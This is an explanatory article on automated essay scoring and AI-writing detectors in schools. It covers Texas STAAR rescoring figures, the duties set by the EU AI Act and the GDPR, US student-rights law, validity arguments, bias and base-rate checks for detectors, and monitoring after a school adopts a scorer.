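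The state charges $50 for each rescore request that does not raise the score, and Texas Assessment's *Reporting Events* states that districts pay for their own requests. If the fee applied to every unsuccessful request in 2026, the total would be about $2.6 million. Parents can also request a rescore, but the school's principal doubts that many of his mostly low-income families would risk $50. Whether a student gets a second reading can therefore depend on how much the district will spend.

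A corrected score can also come too late to count in school ratings. The Arlington district requested rescoring in June, and a quarter of the results it had received for grades 3 to 8 came back higher. In late July, the state agency told the district that a problem on the agency's side would keep the new scores out of that year's ratings, the Star-Telegram reported.

### What the rescoring figures leave open

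About 21% of the 2026 requests led to a higher score. Districts choose which answers to send, so this is not the error rate for all STAAR answers. They have good reason to pick answers that seem underscored or are just short of a passing mark. From spring 2026, they could also download written answers for a whole class, campus or district (Texas Education Agency, 2025), which made choosing easier. In 2025, a higher share of requests succeeded, about 28%, perhaps because districts were sending fewer doubtful cases then.

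*STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reports that rescoring changed the scores of less than 0.5% of all written reading answers, from more than 3.2 million students. This is not the true error rate, because the rescoring requests covered only a small part of those answers, and errors in the rest would not appear in the figure. Scores that were too high would not appear either, because a review can only raise a score or leave it unchanged.

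Computers had given 58% of the raised scores, and people 42%. These shares alone do not show whether computers or people make mistakes more often, because the shares also depend on how many answers of each kind the districts sent. Computers score about three-quarters of all written answers, but the districts may not have sent answers in that proportion. The table works out two possibilities for the 64,489 requests, counting each request as one score.

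| Invented share of requests first scored by computer | Computer scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16% | 35% |
| 40% | 30% | 14% |

Both rows fit the published figures, but human scores look less reliable in one and computer scores in the other. Even the real shares would not show which scores are less reliable, because the answers that people scored first may have been harder.

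Chance alone can also raise scores. Suppose an answer deserves 5 points, and human scorers give it a 4 a quarter of the time, a 5 half the time and a 6 a quarter of the time. If it first received a 5, a rescore would raise it 25% of the time, although the first score was right. If it first received a 4, a rescore would raise it 75% of the time. Because districts pick scores that look too low and a rescore can't lower a score, unbiased scorers could produce success rates like those in Texas.

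*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found very low agreement between human markers of the same physics essays. When the researchers gave an AI some marked essays as examples, its average mark rose from about 54 to 64, near the human average of 66. They warn that the AI could have learned the usual range of marks without learning to tell good essays from bad ones. A human rescore is a second opinion, and the second marker may be no more reliable than the first.

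Some of the Texas results are harder to attribute to chance. In 2025, Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Across the state, scores also rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted. Careful markers should not often differ by four points, so something probably went wrong with these scores. The figures do not separate the engine's scores from human scores, so they do not establish that the engine was at fault.

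A better test would have trained scorers rescore a random sample of answers, some first scored by the engine and some by people, without seeing the original scores. It would count decreases as well as increases. If the engine's scores changed more than the human scores, or mostly in one direction, the state would have evidence of a fault in the engine.

### The agency's defence

The Texas Education Agency attributes the changed scores to the difficulty of judging writing. In a letter to one district, an official pointed out that reviews had changed both human and machine scores, and that districts usually submit only tests with a reasonable chance of going up. Both are fair reasons not to treat the high success rates as proof of a fault in the engine, but they are not evidence that it works well.

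The engine also drew criticism when many students received zeros on essays in the first round of computer scoring. The agency replied that many of those students were retaking the test. Officials say the engine, unlike ChatGPT, does not learn from one answer to the next. That makes its behaviour more stable, but it can still repeat the same mistake on thousands of answers.

The agency also argues that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year, and delay the results. These are reasons to use an engine, but they don't show whether a particular score is right.

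In July 2025, a court accepted the state's evidence and ruled against districts that had challenged the scoring. The court wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a human grader agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". This is correct for a single answer, but having several independent scorers grade a random sample of answers could show whether the engine tends to be too harsh.

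Since December 2025, Texas has rescored essays without a request when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). The rule helps students whose districts would not have paid for a review, but it can miss large errors. A student whose essay was scored four points too low might be three points short of passing and would still need someone to request a review.

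The agency also found wrong scores through an annual review, without any appeals. In September 2026, it gave about 27,200 students additional credit for some of their reading answers, according to Texas Public Radio (2026). That is about twice the number of scores raised on request. Content experts had rescored "text entry" answers for the review, and an agency spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that the automated engine had scored none of them. Routine checks therefore also matter for answers that the engine doesn't score.

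### A reason or a second judgement

Texas parents can get an individual score report through a family portal, according to the Texas Education Agency's *TEA Releases Spring 2026 STAAR® Results for Grades 3–8* (2026). After the first automatic rescoring, districts received a report that compared the original and updated essay scores. If an essay went from 2 to 6, the student can learn from these numbers that two scorers disagreed by four points, but not what the engine had penalised or whether it would do so again.

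A faithful explanation shows why an engine gave an essay its score, while a rescore checks whether the essay deserved it. An explanation might show that the engine took off two points because the essay was short. The student would then have a specific objection but would still not know what score the essay deserved under the rubric, since a short essay may also be a poor one. An engine could also give the right score because of length, and the explanation would then reveal a fault in the engine even though the student had lost nothing.

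For a student who needs a correct score by the end of term, a second judgement is more useful than an explanation. It requires no access to the scoring engine and no trust in an explanation method. The second marker should not see the first score or the reasons for it before giving their own, since an AI label made the teachers in Greece less likely to correct a harsh mark.

A rescore corrects one student's result but does not change the engine or the scores of students who did not appeal. To find other affected answers, the agency could compare the third-grade answers whose scores rose by four points with similar answers whose scores stayed the same, using explanations such as word or feature scores to suggest what the engine had penalised. It could then change that feature in a few hundred answers and score them again with the engine. If the scores fell and the rubric did not justify the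 drop, the agency would know which other answers to rescore, even without an appeal.

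## Legal duties and evidence needed before use

The Texas rescoring process gives a student a second score without explaining the first. European Union law, by contrast, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on AI. Most of the duties in the main statute, the AI Act of 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. The Act divides these duties between the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, such as the school or university that uses it.

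### Education uses on the high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses by field, and its point 3 covers education. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text, which has four uses:

- (a) determining access or admission to educational institutions, or assigning people to them
- (b) evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
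- (c) assessing the level of education that a person will receive or be able to access
- (d) monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests

The same essay scorer could fall under (a) if it scores application essays, (b) if it marks examinations, and (c) if its scores place students in beginner or advanced classes. The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a school needs to compare the stated purpose with its own planned use.

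A high-risk system is legal if it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for these guidelines, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. Businesses could comment until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but none appears to have been published by early December. Even the final version will only be the Commission's interpretation, which courts can reject.

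### Summative and formative assessment

The draft limits point 3(b) to summative assessment, which counts towards a grade or qualification. A scorer that proposes marks for a final examination is high-risk, and so is one that marks coursework during the year if it counts towards the final result. Formative tools, which only give feedback to support learning, are not covered. The European Commission gives the example of software that corrects a student's pronunciation, as long as teachers do not use its output for grades.

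The same feedback can serve both purposes. In another of the draft's examples, a learning assistant gives students feedback and writes a report at the end of each unit. The assistant is high-risk because teachers use the reports to help decide grades. A provider that intends teachers to grade with a scorer therefore cannot avoid the rules by calling it a feedback tool.

A school can also take on a provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A teacher who pastes essays into a general chatbot and records its marks as grades may therefore make the school a provider. The school would then have to test the system and produce technical documentation, which it probably has no means of doing.

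### Exemptions and the profiling exception

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it does one of four limited jobs. The draft illustrates each with an example from education:

| Exempt job | Example in the draft |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Calculating a weighted average of marks that a student already has |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording |
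| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Flagging a sudden change in how an instructor grades |
| Preparing for an assessment | Suggesting questions that a teacher could use to assess a student's readiness for a course |

An essay scorer can hardly qualify for the exemption. The Commission considers scoring or ranking data to be more than a procedural task, and making a specific recommendation about a case to be more than a preparatory one. Human involvement alone does not exempt a system, even if a teacher makes the final decision.

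An AI that marks essays after the teacher and flags disagreements resembles the exempt tool that detects changes in an instructor's grading, but it seems to go beyond the exemption because it gives its own mark to each essay. The Commission allows the exempt tool only to compare decisions with earlier ones. The tool may not work out criteria from those decisions and propose a new assessment. Letting the teacher mark first is still a good way to protect the teacher's judgement.

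None of the exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance, reliability or behaviour. The Commission expects education systems to do this often, and an essay score does seem to evaluate the student's ability. A provider that claims an exemption would have to explain why its system does not profile anyone. The provider makes this assessment itself but must document its reasoning and register the system.

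One example in the draft is hard to reconcile with these limits. A supervisor suspects a student of cheating in an online test and asks an AI system to confirm or deny the suspicion. The system analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission treats the system as exempt because it improves a completed human activity. Yet the system evaluates a student's behaviour, which fits the definition of profiling. The draft also says elsewhere that the exemption does not cover improvements that change a person's legal position, and a report that supports a cheating charge could well do so.

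### Detectors of AI writing and point 3(d)

A misconduct finding can harm a student more than a low mark, but the Commission's draft leaves most uses of AI-writing detectors off the high-risk list. Point 3(d) covers "monitoring and detecting" prohibited behaviour "during tests". The Commission infers that a system must do both, and that the provider must intend it for a controlled testing situation, such as a supervised examination. Plagiarism checks on homework or essays fall outside point 3(d) because students write the work unsupervised and the check happens after submission, without live monitoring. The draft's example is software that compares assignments with a database of existing texts, but the same reasoning applies to a detector that scans a submitted essay for AI writing.

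The case of an exam essay typed under supervision and scanned by a detector the next day is less clear. The student wrote the essay during a test, and under the draft, monitoring can be asynchronous, but the scan involves no live monitoring. A university that wants to use a detector this way should not assume that the system is exempt.

A detector could also become high-risk as part of a larger system. If several components together influence a decision about a person, the Commission assesses them as one system. A marking platform that scores an essay and lowers the score when its built-in detector flags it would therefore fall under point 3(b), along with the detector, although the same detector sold separately would not. This distinction follows the wording of the Act but makes little difference to a student whose essay is flagged.

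### Course comments and inferred emotions

A classifier that sorts course comments into praise and complaints does not assess what any student has learned, so point 3 does not cover it. However, point 4(b) of Annex III covers systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance, so the classifier could be high-risk if a university uses its results in lecturers' appraisals. The university would then have to tell staff and their representatives before using it, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*.

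The Act also bans systems that infer emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says the ban took effect in February 2025. The ban's wording refers to inferring "emotions of a natural person" and has no exception for written text, so it might seem to cover a classifier that labels a student comment "frustrated".

In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission reads the ban more narrowly, as covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as facial expressions or voice. The Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" and the recital that explains the ban both refer to biometric data. The words of a comment are not biometric data. A classifier that infers frustration from them is therefore allowed, while one that infers it from the rhythm of a student's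 typing is banned unless it has a medical or safety purpose.

Under the same reading, the ban does not cover software that searches students' messages for signs of distress. Such software also falls outside point 3(d), because it does not look for cheating in a test. A court could still read the ban literally, since the operative article does not mention biometric data.

### Duties of providers and schools

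Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately", as Agent Liability EU quotes it. The instructions must report the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe any features that help explain its output. A school could use this article to ask for error rates among second-language writers, but it does not require the provider to explain each mark with word scores.

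Article 14, on human oversight, requires a provider to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. DLA Piper notes that they must also be able to override the output or stop the system. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since the teachers in Greece who left harsher marks unchanged when an AI label was attached could have known about over-reliance and still done so.

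Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and monitor the system. According to the wording quoted by activeMind.legal, deployers must also inform people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. A recital adds that deployers should mention the right to an explanation.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

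A student who failed a course could therefore learn that the scorer gave the essay a 2, that a teacher reviewed the score without changing it, and that the essay counted for 40% of the result. The "main elements" may or may not include the reasons for the 2. If the teacher simply accepted the score, an explanation without those reasons would omit most of the decision.

### When the duties apply

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard yet for how transparent an essay scorer must be.

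The postponement covers Articles 6, 13, 14 and 26 but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies to every provision the amendment did not postpone. The right to an explanation therefore already exists on paper, but the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply for another year. A student who invoked Article 86 today would probably face a dispute over whether any system yet counts as high-risk.

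For a high-risk system already on the market by December 2027, the Act will apply to operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private university could therefore keep using an unchanged scorer indefinitely without complying, and the wording also seems to remove the student's right under Article 86.

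### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, applies whether or not a system is on the high-risk list. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written examination answers are personal data, so the GDPR covers a student's essay.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest it. A recital adds that such decisions should not concern children.

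A teacher's signature on automated marks may not take them outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, about a German credit-rating agency, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, an essay score that teachers almost never change could count as a decision, though the Court has not ruled on marking.

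Article 15 then gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court interpreted this right in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

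This is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A fluent rationale that a language model writes after scoring an essay would not meet it if it did not describe how the model had used the essay. The Court's suggestion corresponds to a counterfactual edit, such as rescoring the essay with its spelling corrected. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

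Article 86 of the AI Act grants a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide that right, so AlgoSoc describes it as standing "in the shadow" of the GDPR. But it can cover decisions that the GDPR may not, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. For example, it could apply to a mark that a teacher genuinely reconsidered but still based partly on the scorer's output.

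### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act. Its main student-records law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), lets parents and adult students inspect education records, and schools must respond to reasonable requests to explain them. A family can ask for a hearing if a record is inaccurate or misleading, for example because the school recorded the wrong mark, but not to argue that an essay deserved a higher mark.

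Public schools and universities must also respect the constitutional right to due process. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a student facing a short suspension must hear the charge and, if the student denies it, the evidence behind it. In *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978), the Court required much less procedure for academic judgements. A student accused of using AI therefore has a stronger claim to see the evidence than a student who disputes an automated mark.

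A lawsuit by Houston teachers shows how due process can apply to an opaque score. The school district had used a private company's secret formula to rate teachers by their students' test results. In 2017, a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no way to check whether their ratings were correct, and the district settled. The decision concerned jobs and did not bind other courts, but a student who loses a place at a public university over an unverifiable score could make a similar argument.

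Civil rights law forbids discrimination by race and national origin, but since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, private individuals who sue under the main statute for federally funded schools must prove that the discrimination was intentional. A higher false-alarm rate among non-native writers would not be enough on its own. State rules vary and change quickly. Colorado, for example, passed a law in 2024 that covered automated decisions about education, then postponed it before it took effect.

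The table sets out what a school would need to answer a request under each rule.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What it must explain | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The school | How to interpret and use the outputs | Accuracy, known faults and error rates by group |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff who oversee the system | Its limits and how to override it | Examples of wrong outputs |
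| AI Act, Article 26 | The student | That a high-risk system is in use | A notice |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The student | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | An account of the whole decision, including the teacher's part |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The student | How the system actually used the student's data | A faithful local explanation, such as rescoring an edited essay |
| FERPA | The parent or adult student | What the record means | A key to the score report |
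| US due process, misconduct | The student | The evidence for the charge | The flag, its error rate and any other evidence |

### The validity argument

Only one row of the table clearly calls for an account of how a single output was computed, and none of the rules requires proof that the output was right. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, addresses that question more directly. It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. Validity therefore depends on the use, so an essay scorer may be suitable for choosing which essays a teacher reads first but unsuitable for deciding who graduates.

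A validity argument sets out the claims that connect a score to a decision, then gives the evidence for each. The psychologist Michael Kane developed the version used most widely. Suppose that a college wants to place every student with an essay score below 3 in a remedial writing course. It has to defend four claims:

1. The score reflects how well the essay meets the rubric.
2. The student would get a similar score on another day, with another essay question.
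3. The score indicates how well the student will write in college courses.
4. Students who score below 3 do better with the remedial course than without it.

Agreement with human raters mainly supports the first claim. Even with perfect agreement, the policy would be harmful if the remedial course delayed students without helping them. Explanations also bear mainly on the first claim, by showing whether the scorer responds to qualities in the rubric.

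The standards describe two ways a score can go wrong. It can miss part of what the test should measure, as when a scorer ignores the order of an essay's paragraphs, or it can reflect something irrelevant, such as length or a student's dialect. For automated scoring, the standards state that test developers should document the theoretical and empirical basis of the algorithm and the characteristics of responses at each score level. They also advise against relying on a single test score for a decision that has a major impact on a student.

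### A purpose and a simpler baseline

Given these requirements, a school could run a series of checks, starting with the cheapest, so that it can reject a weak system before spending much on it.

The school should begin by writing down which decision the output will inform, which students it concerns, and what happens to a student if the output is wrong. This statement helps determine the system's legal status. It also exposes vague plans such as "using AI to support marking", which could mean anything from sorting a pile of essays to deciding a degree.

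The school should next compare the system with a simpler method on the same texts, a comparison that Rudin wants suppliers to publish. The simpler method could be a formula based on length and spelling mistakes for essays, or word counts for comments. If the neural scorer reaches a QWK of 0.78 and the formula reaches 0.74, the school would be accepting an opaque system for a gain of 0.04. The school should also compare the system with its present practice. A scorer that errs on 10% of essays might still be an improvement if two of the school's markers disagree on 20%, provided its errors are no larger and are not concentrated among particular students.

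### Agreement with the school's own markers

The thresholds that Williamson, Xi and Breyer of ETS proposed in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012) are a starting point. A scorer's QWK with human raters should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters. If two raters reach 0.85, a scorer with 0.72 meets the first threshold but fails the second because it is 0.13 lower.

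These thresholds are conventions, and a scorer can meet them for the wrong reasons, as the earlier word-counting example shows, so failing them is more informative than passing. The essays should come from the school's own students and courses, because agreement can vary greatly between institutions. Two markers should grade each essay without seeing the machine's score.

### Error rates by student group

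Good overall agreement can hide a fault that affects only some students. Williamson and colleagues therefore also compare average scores within each group:

standardised difference = (average machine score − average human score) / standard deviation of the scores

They suggest looking more closely at any group with a difference above 0.10 in either direction. Suppose one student in ten is still learning English, and scores have a standard deviation of one point. If the machine marks these students 0.18 points too low on average and everyone else 0.02 points too high, the overall difference is zero, and only the comparison by group reveals the problem. The method uses human marks as the standard, so it cannot detect a bias that the human raters share.

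AI-writing detectors are the best-known case. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by non-native writers and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with about 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

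The likely cause was that the detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the next word. Language models produce predictable text, but so do people with a limited vocabulary. Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by having ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. When it enriched the word choice in the TOEFL essays, the false-alarm rate fell to about 12%. When it simplified the American essays, the rate rose to about 57%. ChatGPT's edits also added some machine-written wording, which could help explain the rise but not the fall.

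The study was small, and the two groups differed in age and essay topic as well as first language. It did not include Turnitin's detector. Later in 2023, Turnitin reported that its detector's false-alarm rate was 1.4% for English learners and 1.3% for native writers on texts of at least 300 words, with higher rates for shorter texts. In 2024, Jiang, Hao and colleagues at ETS trained detectors on essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and found no bias against non-native writers. A detector trained on essays by both groups should be less likely to misclassify simple English as machine writing.

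More recent results show how much detectors differ. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas found that the best commercial detector made almost no false alarms on most kinds of text, while an older open-source one flagged at least 30% of human writing. Their texts included news and reviews but no student essays. Stowe and colleagues tested 16 detection systems on student essays in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (2025). The biases varied by system, but essays by English learners were more likely to be labelled machine-written, especially when those students were not White. Human judges detected machine writing poorly but showed no significant bias.

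The 61% figure therefore does not describe detectors on sale today, and a good result for one detector does not show that another is accurate. A university needs false-alarm rates for the version it would use, measured on essays by its own groups of students. It also needs enough essays, because a detector that makes no false alarms on *n* human-written essays could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). With no false alarms on 91 essays, the true rate could still be about 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 essays with no false alarms.

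### How often a flag is right

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many wrong accusations if few students cheat. Suppose 1,000 students submit essays, 5% of which are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Machine-written | Written by the student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 19 | 64 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

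Of the 64 flags, 45 are right and 19 are wrong, so 30% of the flagged students are innocent. The general formula, with *p* as the share of machine-written essays, *d* as the detection rate and *f* as the false-alarm rate, is

share of flags that are right = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If only 1% of the essays are machine-written, the share falls from 70% to 31% with the same detector. A supplier cannot calculate this share for a university because it depends on how many students there use AI to write their essays.

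Group differences make the problem worse. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 students are non-native writers and the same proportion of each group cheats. If the detector falsely flags 6% of honest non-native writers and 1% of other honest students, its overall false-alarm rate is still 2%.

| Writers | Essays | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-native | 200 | 9 | 11.4 | 44% |
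| Native | 800 | 36 | 7.6 | 83% |
| All | 1,000 | 45 | 19 | 70% |

A flag on a non-native writer's work would more likely be wrong than right, but a panel that knew only the overall figures would treat it, like any other flag, as 70% likely to be right.

A panel can use the same arithmetic to work out how much more evidence it needs. In the first example, the odds that a flagged essay is machine-written are 45 to 19. To reach 95% certainty, or odds of 19 to 1, the panel would need independent evidence that is about eight times as likely to appear if the student cheated as if they did not. A missing revision history may be much weaker than that, since many honest students write offline and paste in the result.

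Vanderbilt University submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. Before switching off the company's detector in 2023, the university calculated that even the 1% false-alarm rate Turnitin claimed would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers.

### Shortcuts, explanations and reviewers

A system that passes the group comparison may still rely on shortcuts, so the school should edit a few hundred essays and score them again. Before seeing the results, it should decide which edits ought to change the score. Padding or a new font should make no difference, while replacing the argument with fluent text on another topic should lower the score sharply. Because some scorers vary from run to run, the school should also score the unedited essays twice. If 3% of essays change grade between the two unedited runs and 11% change grade after padding, the padding accounts for the change in about 8%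 of essays.

A school that plans to show explanations to students or teachers should test whether the explanations are faithful to this particular scorer. It should also check that they stay the same on repeated runs and do better than random highlights. If the explanations fail, it is better to show none. The school could still use the scorer for a limited purpose, but it would have to answer students' questions by rescoring edited essays or having someone mark the original again.

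The reviewers need testing as well. The simplest way is to slip essays with deliberately wrong scores into their normal work and count how many they correct. If a scorer gives 8% of essays the wrong grade and reviewers catch half of those, 400 of every 10,000 essays would still have the wrong grade after human review. A school that promises "a human checks every score" should know how many wrong grades its reviewers miss. The test should also include essays with correct scores, because a reviewer who changed every score would catch all the errors but introduce many new ones.

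### Monitoring after adoption

Suppliers update their models, teachers set new questions, and students learn what the scorer rewards. A school can detect an update by keeping a fixed set of essays and rescoring it every month. To detect changes in its students' writing, it also needs staff to mark a random sample of current essays without seeing the machine's score. Appeals cannot replace this sample, as the Texas figures show.

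With a random sample of 400 essays, a measured error rate of 4% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. A sample this size can reveal a doubling of the error rate in the whole year group, but not in a group that contributes only 40 of the essays. To detect a doubling there, the school would have to sample more heavily from small groups or combine results from several terms.

Someone must also have the authority to suspend the system, and the threshold for doing so must be agreed before it goes into use. If the school waits until errors appear, it must choose between defending marks it has already issued and regrading them in the middle of a term. It therefore needs to keep the essays, the scores and the version of the model for at least as long as students can appeal. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which may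 be too short for a degree result that a student can challenge a year later.
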